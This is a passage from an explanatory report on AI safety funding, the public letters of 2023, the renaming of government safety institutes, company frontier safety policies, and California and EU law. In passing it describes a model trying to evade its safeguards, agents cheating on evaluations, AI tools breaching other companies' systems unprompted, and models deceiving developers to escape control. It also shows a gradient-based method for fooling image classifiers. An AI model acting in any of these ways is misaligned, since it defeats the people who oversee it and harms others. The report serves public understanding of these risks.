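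Research papers give the community results that outsiders can use. Redwood Research, which is to get more than $70 million over two years, developed methods for keeping a model under control even if it tries to get around its safeguards. The British government's AI institute took up this work. Prizes are the cheapest of the four. At a computer vision conference, the FTX fund put $30,000 into prizes for making models harder to fool. A prize lets a funder choose the problem and attract people who would never apply for a job in AI safety.

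Other fields, too, recruit through scholarships, seminars and prizes, but AI safety is unusual in how few people pay for all of them. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes researchers in Berkeley, San Francisco and London who work, live and socialize with one another and often with their funders. Transformer discloses that its own main funder is Coefficient. The article reports that researchers often post findings on LessWrong instead of submitting them to journals, which is quick but means fewer outsiders check them. David Krueger asked AI safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places, and one answer was, "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

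The researchers have reasons for this. Reviews can take months, and models change a great deal in that time. Overworked reviewers also increasingly leave the reviewing to chatbots. For years most academics dismissed the subject as fringe, so the people who cared about it had to organize on their own.

### Do funders set the agenda?

Russell described the value alignment problem and MIRI published its agenda in 2014, before Open Philanthropy paid either of them, so its grants can't have produced those ideas. The dates don't show what would have happened without the money. The Berkeley grant gives better evidence of that than most, because Russell didn't plan to announce a center without substantial new funding. But he had also applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million over ten years, so a center might have opened later anyway.

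The end of the FTX fund looks like a natural experiment, because it removed funding for reasons unrelated to the research. If funders determine what researchers study, the fund's grantees should have dropped their subjects more often than similar researchers who had other support. The field's continued growth is weak evidence either way, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month, which brought in attention and new money.

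In 2025 the influence was more direct. Coefficient published a list of research directions it wanted to fund, and its grants for technical safety rose from $46 million to $157 million. Applicants had a strong incentive to fit their plans to the list, though some had surely planned such work already. Comparing their proposals with their earlier publications would help show which applicants had changed their plans. Coefficient also creates organizations, and its staff say they consider it part of their job to help start those they think should exist.

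Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety thinks the interest in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a model's internal parts produce its answers, is misguided. He blames its popularity on "Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who study language models, joked in 2024 that researchers go along with the trend because "there is free pizza", students need advisers and funders need recipients.

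On the other hand, Coefficient Giving has sometimes followed the researchers. It admits that it was slow to see that more capable models made technical safety research more worthwhile, and that a smaller fund was already paying for such work. Years of support for MIRI also didn't make its mathematical approach the field's main one, and experiments on existing models took over with help from companies that could sell the results.

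Grants have probably had more effect on how many people work on AI safety, and where, than on its basic ideas. They also reflect what a funder leaves out. Because Karnofsky ranked job loss low, an economist studying automation had little reason to apply to Open Philanthropy, though she still had her usual sources of support.

### The charge of being too close to the companies

In 2026 critics attacked effective altruism from nearly opposite directions. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Trump administration accused the movement of spreading "doom" about AI. Critics of the administration replied that the attack was a distraction from the public's own growing concern. In November, *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argued that the movement had grown too close to AI companies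 and too willing to hand the future over to AI.

Jacob Davis argues in Jacobin that effective altruists now mostly fund one another. By his count, global health, the cause that first made the movement well known, got about $150 million from Coefficient in 2025, less than a third of what Coefficient gave to work on long-term risks. He adds that AI safety fails the movement's own tests. In his view, it isn't tractable, because nobody has a reliable plan for making advanced AI safe, and it isn't neglected, because Anthropic sells shares at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion.

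The first point sets too high a standard, since research can lower a risk without removing it. The second conflates Anthropic's valuation with funding for safety research. The valuation reflects the profits investors expect from selling AI, and most of that money will never pay for safety research. The share going to global health has fallen, but the amount is growing. In July, GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) announced a large increase in Coefficient's support for GiveWell's work.

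Davis has a stronger case when he says that safety research often makes AI more capable. Learning from human feedback, for example, helped make ChatGPT a product. A donor who funded such work to reduce the danger may also have sped up the AI race.

The evidence of personal ties is also strong. METR, a nonprofit that tests the leading companies' models, has a founder and several researchers who came from those companies. It has also hired people from Coefficient and other organizations close to effective altruism. Transformer's sources said people generally handle such conflicts of interest in good faith. But these ties don't always keep grantees quiet. The Center for AI Safety, which received $4 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023, published the November 2026 statement against Anthropic.

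The conflict could soon become harder to manage. Torres (2026) predicts in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* that Anthropic's sale of shares will bring billions of dollars to effective altruism, because so many people at the company belong to the movement. Coefficient is also preparing for a wave of new donations, which Berger expects the AI boom to produce. Coefficient has long said its grantees need more donors, partly to correct its own blind spots. But a group that tests Anthropic's models would gain little independence by replacing Moskovitz's money with gifts from Anthropic's shareholders.

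## From the open letters of 2023 to government security institutes

In the spring of 2023 two nonprofits published short public appeals about the dangers of AI. By early November, 28 countries and the European Union had signed a declaration on AI safety, and Britain and the United States had each announced a government institute for it. By June 2025 both institutes had removed the word "safety" from their names.

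### The pause letter and the extinction statement

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If they didn't agree quickly, it said, governments should impose a moratorium. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write safety rules that would ensure any system following them was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) added that the pause would not stop AI research in general or affect products already on the market.

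The letter presents the dangers as four questions: whether to let machines spread propaganda, whether to automate all jobs, whether to develop minds that might replace us, and whether to risk losing control of civilization. As remedies, it calls for liability for harm caused by AI, watermarks on synthetic media, and institutions to deal with economic disruption. Neither the dangers nor the remedies include discrimination, which is one reason Gebru and her coauthors objected to the letter.

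By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures. The signers included Bart Selman, who had co-led the 2009 panel that wanted to reassure the public, and Michael Osborne, who had helped estimate that 47 percent of American jobs were at risk. The heads of Getty Images and Stability AI both signed while their companies were fighting each other in court over copyright. People with very different worries could agree on the text, as they had with the Puerto Rico letter.

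No leading company paused. Elon Musk, who signed, had registered a new AI company, xAI, that same month.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signers Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who ran the three leading laboratories, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. No one from Meta's leadership signed.

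The statement was deliberately short. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes its preamble, which says that people find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. In *Statement on AI Extinction*, a post on LessWrong, the organizers hoped to bring the subject "further into the overton window", the range of opinions that people can express without seeming extreme. The statement doesn't explain how AI might cause extinction. Bova's *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI’s Threat to Humanity* (2023) reports that the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, listed some ways in an email to a news site, including the use of AI to create biological weapons.

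Hendrycks also named misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks, and the press release calls it crucial to address the harm AI already does. But people signed only the one-sentence statement, which names no AI risk except extinction.

The three laboratory heads signed the statement, which required nothing of them. They were not among the prominent signers of the letter that called for a pause in their work. They had a respectable reason to avoid a pause, since a company that stops alone may only fall behind less careful rivals. Altman also said that the letter missed most of the technical nuance about where a pause was needed. Their signatures show that they would acknowledge the risk in public, but do not show what they would give up to reduce it.

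The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war suited governments because they already had agencies, laboratories and secrecy rules for both, and their officials were used to planning for disasters that might never happen.

### What 28 countries signed at Bletchley

Britain had mostly left AI to its existing regulators before it held the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The summit took place at Bletchley Park, where Turing and Good had broken codes during the war. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for participants, defines AI safety broadly, as preventing and reducing physical, psychological or economic harms from AI, whether to one person or the whole world. It then limits the summit to misuse, such as help with a biological attack, and loss of control over advanced systems. The government left misinformation, discrimination and mass automation to its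 own domestic work and to international bodies such as the OECD and the Council of Europe.

Officials did not use the word "safety" consistently. Matt Clifford helped to organize the safety summit for the prime minister, and bias was not part of it. But according to the UK Parliament's transcript of a committee hearing, he told members of parliament that unacceptable bias in an AI system "is a safety risk".

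The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) also covers broad concerns before frontier risks. Its third paragraph lists ten matters that need attention, including fairness, accountability, bias mitigation and privacy, and calls them all "critically important". "Safety" is one of the ten, between regulation and human oversight. The fourth paragraph turns to "particular safety risks" at the frontier, meaning intentional misuse and problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent". It mentions cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

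The difference in emphasis is clearest in what the governments promised to do. They welcomed work under way elsewhere on fairness and the other listed matters, but resolved to "intensify and sustain" their own cooperation on frontier risks, build a shared body of evidence, develop safety tests and meet again. The declaration never uses the words "extinction" or "existential". It refers to employment only as an area in which people already use AI, and does not mention job losses caused by AI.

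China, India, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria were among the broad group that signed the declaration. A smaller group of rich countries and companies took up the practical work of testing models together, which the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) described the next day. The statement lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but none of those five countries.

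### Harris's question and Biden's order

On the summit's first day, Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, gave a speech at the United States embassy in London. She began with cyberattacks and biological weapons, which people call existential because they could endanger humanity. She said other threats also "feel existential" to many people (Harris, 2023, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*). Her examples were an old man who lost his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatened her with fake explicit photographs, and a family whose young father was imprisoned because of biased face recognition.

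Harris deliberately stretched the word "existential". In Bostrom's sense a wrongful arrest isn't existential, however terrible it is for the person arrested. By asking who suffers, she rejected his way of ranking harms. She wanted a definition of AI safety that covered "the full spectrum of AI risk". She didn't say how a government should divide its money between preventing harms like the old man's and preventing a biological attack, and she didn't mention machines escaping human control in her speech.

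| | Pause letter | Extinction statement | Bletchley Declaration | Harris's speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to humanity | Loss of control; replacement by machines | Extinction | Loss of control; catastrophic harm | Cyberattacks and biological weapons |
| Discrimination | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | One of ten listed matters | Wrongful imprisonment |
| Jobs | Automation of all work | Not mentioned | Not mentioned as a harm | Workers' rights, in a pledge by foundations |
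| Remedy | A pause, then regulation | None specified | Research, testing and further summits | Standards, testing and new laws |

Ten foundations made the pledge in the last column, committing an initial $200 million to aims such as preventing discrimination and protecting workers. Harris also announced the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which would write standards for testing models. The institute could help with the biological weapon but could do little about the healthcare plan, because the insurer makes the decisions about the plan and the institute would have no authority over insurers.

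Two days earlier, President Biden had signed Executive Order 14110, which Wang uses as his example of a text in which rival groups could each find their own concern. The order covered many subjects, but its main binding duties on companies were much narrower. Under a Cold War law on defense production, any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations had to report to the government and include the results of its safety tests. This requirement was aimed at models that might help amateurs make weapons, carry out powerful cyberattacks or evade human control by deception. On discrimination and jobs, the order mostly required federal agencies to write guidance and reports.

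RNZ (2023) described the order as giving the government more oversight of systems that could threaten national security, the economy, public health or safety. This summary fits the order's binding part but omits civil rights. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The reporting duty ended with it, but civil rights laws, which Congress had passed long before, remained in force.

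### Where the security framing came from

Computer scientists had studied attacks on learning systems since the early 2000s, when senders of spam began choosing words to slip past filters. The subject grew after 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues at Google and elsewhere found that tiny changes to a picture could make an image classifier give a wrong answer with great confidence. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow, who later signed the extinction statement, and two colleagues published a simple method for finding such changes:

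altered picture = original picture + ε × sign(gradient of the error)

The gradient shows, for each number in the picture, whether raising or lowering it would increase the model's error. The attacker then changes every number by the same small amount, ε, in the direction that increases the error. Suppose a simple model multiplies each of 150,000 numbers by a weight, with an average size of 0.01, and adds up the results. Changing every number by 0.007 shifts the total by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,000 = 10.5, which can easily reverse the model's answer, although nobody looking at the picture would notice the change. In the best-known example, a model classified a picture as a panda with 57.7 percent confidence before the change and as a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence after it.

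In this research, the AI system is the target of attacks. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence", a report from February 2018, is instead about people who use a working system to harm others. Its 26 authors came from the Future of Humanity Institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, OpenAI and other organizations, and included Dario Amodei. The security and existential framings thus shared some early authors.

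"Malicious Use" mainly argues that AI can reduce the work needed to carry out an attack. A criminal who wants to trick people by email can send one crude message to millions or spend hours on a convincing message to one victim. If a machine can research each victim and write the message, the criminal can send convincing messages to millions. The report applies this reasoning to digital, physical and political security, but excludes indirect threats to security, such as mass unemployment. It recommends that researchers consider misuse before they publish. A year later, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for several months because of concerns about misuse.

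Meanwhile, governments were worrying about rival states. In 2017 China announced a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The next year the United States Congress created a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, whose members included Eric Horvitz, the organizer of the 2009 panel. The commission concluded in 2021 that the country was unprepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China.

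Officials can cite security as a reason both to protect the public from misuse and to compete with another state, but these goals can require opposite policies. Someone worried about biological weapons may want a company to delay a model until it has better safeguards, and the same delay may seem dangerous to someone worried about China.

### From Safety to Action to Impact

The summits that followed Bletchley gradually dropped its emphasis on safety. The second, held in Seoul in May 2024, was officially called the AI Seoul Summit, and its declaration put innovation and inclusion alongside safety. Sixteen companies promised at the summit to publish policies on severe risks. The American AI Safety Institute released its strategy as the summit opened. MeriTalk's *Commerce Unveils Vision for New AI Safety Institute* describes the strategy's aim as advancing the science of AI safety and helping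 people to innovate responsibly.

France called the third meeting, in February 2025, the AI Action Summit. Its program included the future of work and AI in the public interest, so labor returned to the agenda as the emphasis on catastrophe weakened. About 60 countries signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain did not. The American vice president, JD Vance, told the meeting that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The British government complained that the statement didn't deal adequately with national security.

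India held the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and called it the AI Impact Summit. Safety, which had given the first summit its name, was now the subject of one of seven working groups, called "safe and trusted AI". The others covered subjects such as skills, science, access to computing and economic development.

France made these changes to attract investment, and India made them to win poorer countries a larger share of the technology. Both could have these aims without believing that the Bletchley summit had exaggerated the danger. The renamed summits also returned to subjects that Britain had left to other forums in 2023.

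### Britain's institute, before and after

In the foreword to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the minister responsible quotes I. J. Good's advice that it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously. The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid progress in AI. It would test advanced models but would not regulate companies, decide on releases or certify any system as safe. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* includes both safety and security in the institute's scope.

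The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* lists tools for checking training data for bias as an example of what the institute would provide. The institute later hired Chris Summerfield, a neuroscientist at Oxford, to direct research on AI's effects on society, according to one of its progress reports.

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, the UK technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at a security conference in Munich that the AI Safety Institute had been renamed the AI Security Institute. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* states that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle (2025) gave more detail ten days later in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee.

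| Founding plan, 2023 | After February 2025 |
|---|---|
| Misuse: hacking, biology, chemistry, weapons, persuasion | Kept, and now the main reason for the institute |
| Effects on society: bias, discrimination, privacy, manipulation, trust in institutions | Bias dropped by name; attacks on democratic values mentioned |
| Strength of safeguards and security of systems | Testing of models continues, "open or closed" |
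| Loss of control | Absent from the press release; kept in Kyle's letter |
| No equivalent | A team on criminal misuse, including fraud and child sexual abuse images |

Kyle said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change". Ian Hogarth, its chair, added that it had focused on security from the start. Neither claim fits the founding document, which included bias and systemic discrimination in one of four areas for testing. But Hogarth's claim fits better with the tests of five models that the institute published in May 2024, which covered chemistry and biology, hacking, autonomous tasks and safeguards, but not bias. The renaming may therefore have ended a plan to test for bias more than an active program.

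The renamed institute continued its work on loss of control. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, an international fund of about £15 million for alignment research. It also continued to study persuasion, and Summerfield and his colleagues published experiments in which almost 77,000 people in Britain discussed politics with chatbots. Both subjects could interest a security official, but they would also have fit the 2023 plan. For most of the institute's research, the change was mainly in how ministers justified it, since work on crime and national security is easier to defend to voters than work to keep AI from surprising humanity.

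The change did affect the institute's work on bias. Kyle wrote that other parts of his department were dealing with bias, for example through the Fairness Innovation Challenge. That program had started in 2023 with up to £400,000 for projects against discrimination, while the team that became the institute had started with £100 million. Government work on bias continued, but with far less money and without early access to unreleased models. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports criticism from Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which had counted biased hiring algorithms as a safety problem.

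The same press release announced an agreement with Anthropic to find uses for AI in public services. The government was therefore becoming a partner of a company whose models the institute tests. The founding plan had also aimed at wider use of AI, but Kyle put economic growth in the headline.

### The American institute changes its client

The American changes went further. In March 2025 Wired reported that new instructions to researchers working with the U.S. AI Safety Institute no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness", and instead included a request for work on reducing "ideological bias". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) uses "bias" in the same sense when it describes a 2025 order that bars the government from using models with "ideological biases or social agendas". Fairness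 researchers measure bias by comparing errors between groups, as ProPublica did with COMPAS. In the newer sense, a developer who corrects a model to treat groups more equally could be accused of introducing bias.

On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, changed the institute's name to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*, he complained that national security had long served as a pretext for censorship and regulation, but he kept it as the center's main reason for testing models. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) notes that the center would still write guidance and evaluate systems for vulnerabilities.

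NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the center's current duties under its third and latest name. The founding duties below come from the Commerce Department's November 2023 announcement and from the institute's first year.

| Duty | Founding institute | Center since 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | For safety, security and testing | For security, and voluntary |
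| Testing before release | Agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Renegotiated, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI added |
| Risks to examine | Emerging risks and "known impacts" | "Demonstrable risks", such as hacking, biology and chemical weapons |
| Marking synthetic media | Included | Not listed |
| Foreign models | Not listed | Tests for hidden access and foreign influence |
| Foreign rules | Cooperation with allied institutes | Guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" |

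Much of the technical work continued. Before its renaming, the institute had set up a taskforce with the defense, energy and intelligence agencies to test models for national-security risks. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* reports that this taskforce has continued to expand. NIST also says that the center renegotiated its earlier agreements with companies to reflect the commerce secretary's directions, and that it has worked jointly with the British institute. The center's research blog discusses AI agents that cheat on evaluations, which Amodei and his coauthors would have called reward hacking in 2016.

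Loss of control is missing from the list of duties, though, and the word "demonstrable" makes it hard to add, because Bostrom and Yudkowsky had warned about a danger that nobody has yet demonstrated. The restriction keeps the center from spending its time on speculation, but waiting for a demonstration could mean acting too late on a danger that might be irreversible.

The larger change is in whom the center serves. Harris had said the institute would test models "for public use". The center is now "industry's primary point of contact" in the government. A presentation by NIST (2026) lists its five areas of focus as the adoption of AI throughout the economy, foreign conditions that favor American AI, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection of American AI from adversaries. Only secure deployment would clearly have belonged in the 2023 institute. The center has assessed several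 models from the Chinese company Z.ai. Such tests can reveal weaknesses, but they also give American companies an official account of a competitor's product.

In Britain, the new name mostly gave existing research a different justification, except for research on bias. In the United States, the renamed institute took on new duties that safety work did not require, such as opposing other countries' regulations.

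### Secret benchmarks, "super intelligence" and consumer law in 2026

In June 2026 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order that begins by crediting American leadership partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with regulation. The order nevertheless sets up a framework for companies to volunteer frontier models for testing. The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, will use a secret benchmark to decide which models count as frontier models, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. Secrecy makes it harder for a company to train a model to the test, but it also prevents outside researchers from checking whether the test measures anything useful.

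Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported on 3 August that the government's voluntary tests would measure models' ability to hack. The article calls them cybersecurity tests, although its headline calls them safety tests. A few days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. Under Habli's definitions, the breaches would be safety accidents if nobody told the tools to carry them out, because no malicious person would be involved. The government's response treats models' hacking skill as the problem, and the tests would not show why a model used that skill without permission. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the testing framework was still unpublished in September.

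On 29 September Trump ordered another change of terminology, with "Super Intelligence" to replace "Artificial Intelligence" (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition. If agencies use the term for simple programs too, such as one that sorts mail, they lose the usual name for the machine Bostrom feared, much as "alignment" lost its connection with superintelligence once companies applied it to chatbots.

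The new term has been awkward in practice. On 13 November, while a telecommunications failure grounded flights across the country, a reporter asked the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, whether AI might be responsible. Hendrix (2026) recounts in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* that Mullin first corrected the reporter's vocabulary, saying, "We call it 'SI' around here, remember."

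The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law, has used powers that don't depend on any definition of AI. Ruiz wrote in *Trump renamed AI "Super Intelligence"* on 1 October that the agency had confirmed an investigation, which doesn't by itself show that anyone broke the law. The FTC can compel a company under investigation to hand over documents and require its executives to testify, and a settlement can oblige the company to change its products.

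The law forbids deceptive and unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. A company that advertised careful safeguards while hiding their failures could be liable for deception, even if the commission had no view on whether AI threatens humanity. Companies that market themselves as safe are the most exposed to deception claims because they make the most promises.

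Consumer law can also cover discrimination. In December 2023 the FTC banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition for surveillance, after its system had wrongly flagged shoppers as thieves, more often in mainly Black and Asian neighborhoods. The man in Harris's speech who lost his healthcare plan might have a similar complaint. A worker whose employer replaces her with a machine would not, because she isn't the customer. The FTC can act before an injury occurs, but it has to show that the injury is likely, which is feasible for leaked private data and very hard for a catastrophe without precedent.

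## Which harms count in company safety policies and in law

Unlike consumer law, laws and company policies on frontier models list certain catastrophes and require developers to look for them in advance. The definition of a catastrophe therefore determines what a company has to test for, report and prevent. For example, a 2025 California law counts an incident as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, while the threshold in OpenAI's own policy is thousands.

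### The companies' own thresholds

In a frontier safety framework, a company names the dangerous capabilities it will test its models for and the safeguards it will add when a model has them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is meant to prevent severe harm, which it defines as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. Severity is one of five criteria a risk must meet. The risk must also be plausible, measurable and "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused the same harm with the tools of 2021, and the harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI decided that biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself meet all five.

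The last two criteria exclude some harms that are large enough to qualify. If four million workers lost jobs that paid $60,000 a year, they would lose $240 billion a year in wages. That might count as economic damage, though employers' savings could offset it. But job loss usually builds up gradually, and governments can respond with benefits, taxes and training. Wrongful denials of benefits may not count as "net new", because agencies were already making them with older software. An earlier version also covered persuasion, but OpenAI dropped it and now handles political manipulation through its usage rules and misuse investigations.

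Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes catastrophic risks as the most severe potential harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", but gives no number of deaths or dollars. Its capability thresholds are more specific. One is the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a known biological or chemical weapon. Another is the ability to replace the rare experts needed to design a new one with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also does not quantify "severe harm". It covers weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, automated AI research and models that might undermine human control.

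Anthropic and Google DeepMind both check whether AI can replace their own researchers, but not other workers. A model crosses one of Anthropic's thresholds if it could do the work of all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Google DeepMind checks whether AI could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. The companies treat such a result as a warning that AI progress may be about to accelerate, and respond with tighter security and monitoring, but they don't count the researchers' loss of their jobs as a harm.

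Executives make the final decisions at Anthropic and OpenAI, with oversight from their boards. Employees of both companies can report policy violations. Anthropic promises outside review of its risk reports in some circumstances, but none of the three policies sets up a complaints procedure for people a model has harmed. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticizes Google DeepMind for relying on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

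### When Anthropic would still have to stop

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised in its first safety policy, from September 2023, to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve company policies it compared.

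On 24 February 2026 Anthropic withdrew the unconditional promise. It argued that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. In its view, if a careful company stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen.

The company still commits itself to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Neither commitment would apply in a close race with even one careless rival. Anthropic could then carry on, although it would have to explain its reasoning and get approval from its board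 and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees. In April Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause appropriate, but outsiders can't hold it to a pause it hasn't promised.

Anthropic's argument is sound if its rivals would not slow down in response to a pause. But every company can make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them will stop. OpenAI had already included a similar exception in its policy in 2025. It may relax its safeguards after a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection, if it says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival. Under the same policy, however, OpenAI must halt development of a model that reaches the highest danger level until it has specified adequate safeguards, so its promise to stop is now firmer on paper than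 Anthropic's.

### The Blueprint and California's two bills

The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights had a much wider scope. It applied to automated systems that could meaningfully affect people's "rights, opportunities, or access to critical resources or services", regardless of how much computing power they used or how few people they harmed. It called for testing before use, protection from discrimination, an explanation of decisions and access to a person who could correct a mistake. Its section on safe systems mentioned apps that make nude images of people without their consent. Wang traces this idea of safety to conventional safety science. But the Blueprint was only guidance, so nobody could sue under it.

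California's legislature took the opposite approach in SB 1047, which it passed in 2024. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, the bill would at first have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations at a cost of over $100 million. It was meant to prevent "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes that a model commits with little human oversight. The definition also included other threats of comparable severity. The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of such harm, and the state's attorney general would have enforced the bill.

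Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. He objected in the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that the bill did not account for whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. A fairness researcher could have made the same objection, since even a small model can do a lot of damage when a benefits office uses it.

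A year later Newsom signed SB 53, although his objection to SB 1047 applies equally to it. SB 53 also focuses on catastrophic harms and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, wherever people use them. The main difference is that SB 53 doesn't prohibit the release of a dangerous model. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) calls SB 1047 a stricter version of the new law.

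The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk in two parts. First, a frontier model must be likely enough to contribute materially to the "death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Second, the incident must involve the model doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
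- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The law requires both the casualty figure and one of these acts, although the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists them as alternatives. An earlier draft, analyzed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, set the casualty threshold at 100 people and included a duty to hire outside auditors from 2030. The final law lowered the threshold and removed the auditing requirement.

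Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. All frontier developers have to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts as such an incident if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk, even when nobody has been hurt. Members of the public can report incidents too, but the state's Office of Emergency Services has to review only the developers' reports.

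Only the attorney general can seek penalties, of at most $1 million per violation. That is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company in the top category. The law also protects employees who work on these risks from retaliation for reporting a danger and lets them sue over it, but it gives no such right to people who lose a job or a benefit because of a model.

Still, SB 53 has changed which harms OpenAI counts. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements. It includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. OpenAI's own thresholds are "thousands" of victims and "hundreds of billions" of dollars. These mean at least 2,000 victims and $200 billion, which are 40 and 200 times higher, respectively, than those in the new framework.

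### The European Union's two sets of rules

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates powerful models and risky uses. For general-purpose models, it defines a systemic risk partly by foreseeable harm to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". The definition sets no minimum number of victims. The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities that create such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission can fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more.

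Since freedom from discrimination is a fundamental right, this definition could cover biased models. But companies can show that they comply by following a narrower, voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. The code requires them to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Early drafts also included large-scale illegal discrimination, but the third draft, in March 2025, moved discrimination to a list of risks that companies could consider. The final code mentions discrimination and sexual images made without consent only as examples of further risks.

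The code also led OpenAI to include harmful manipulation in its legal framework, a year after the company had removed persuasion from its own policy. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and relies more on monitoring after release than on testing beforehand.

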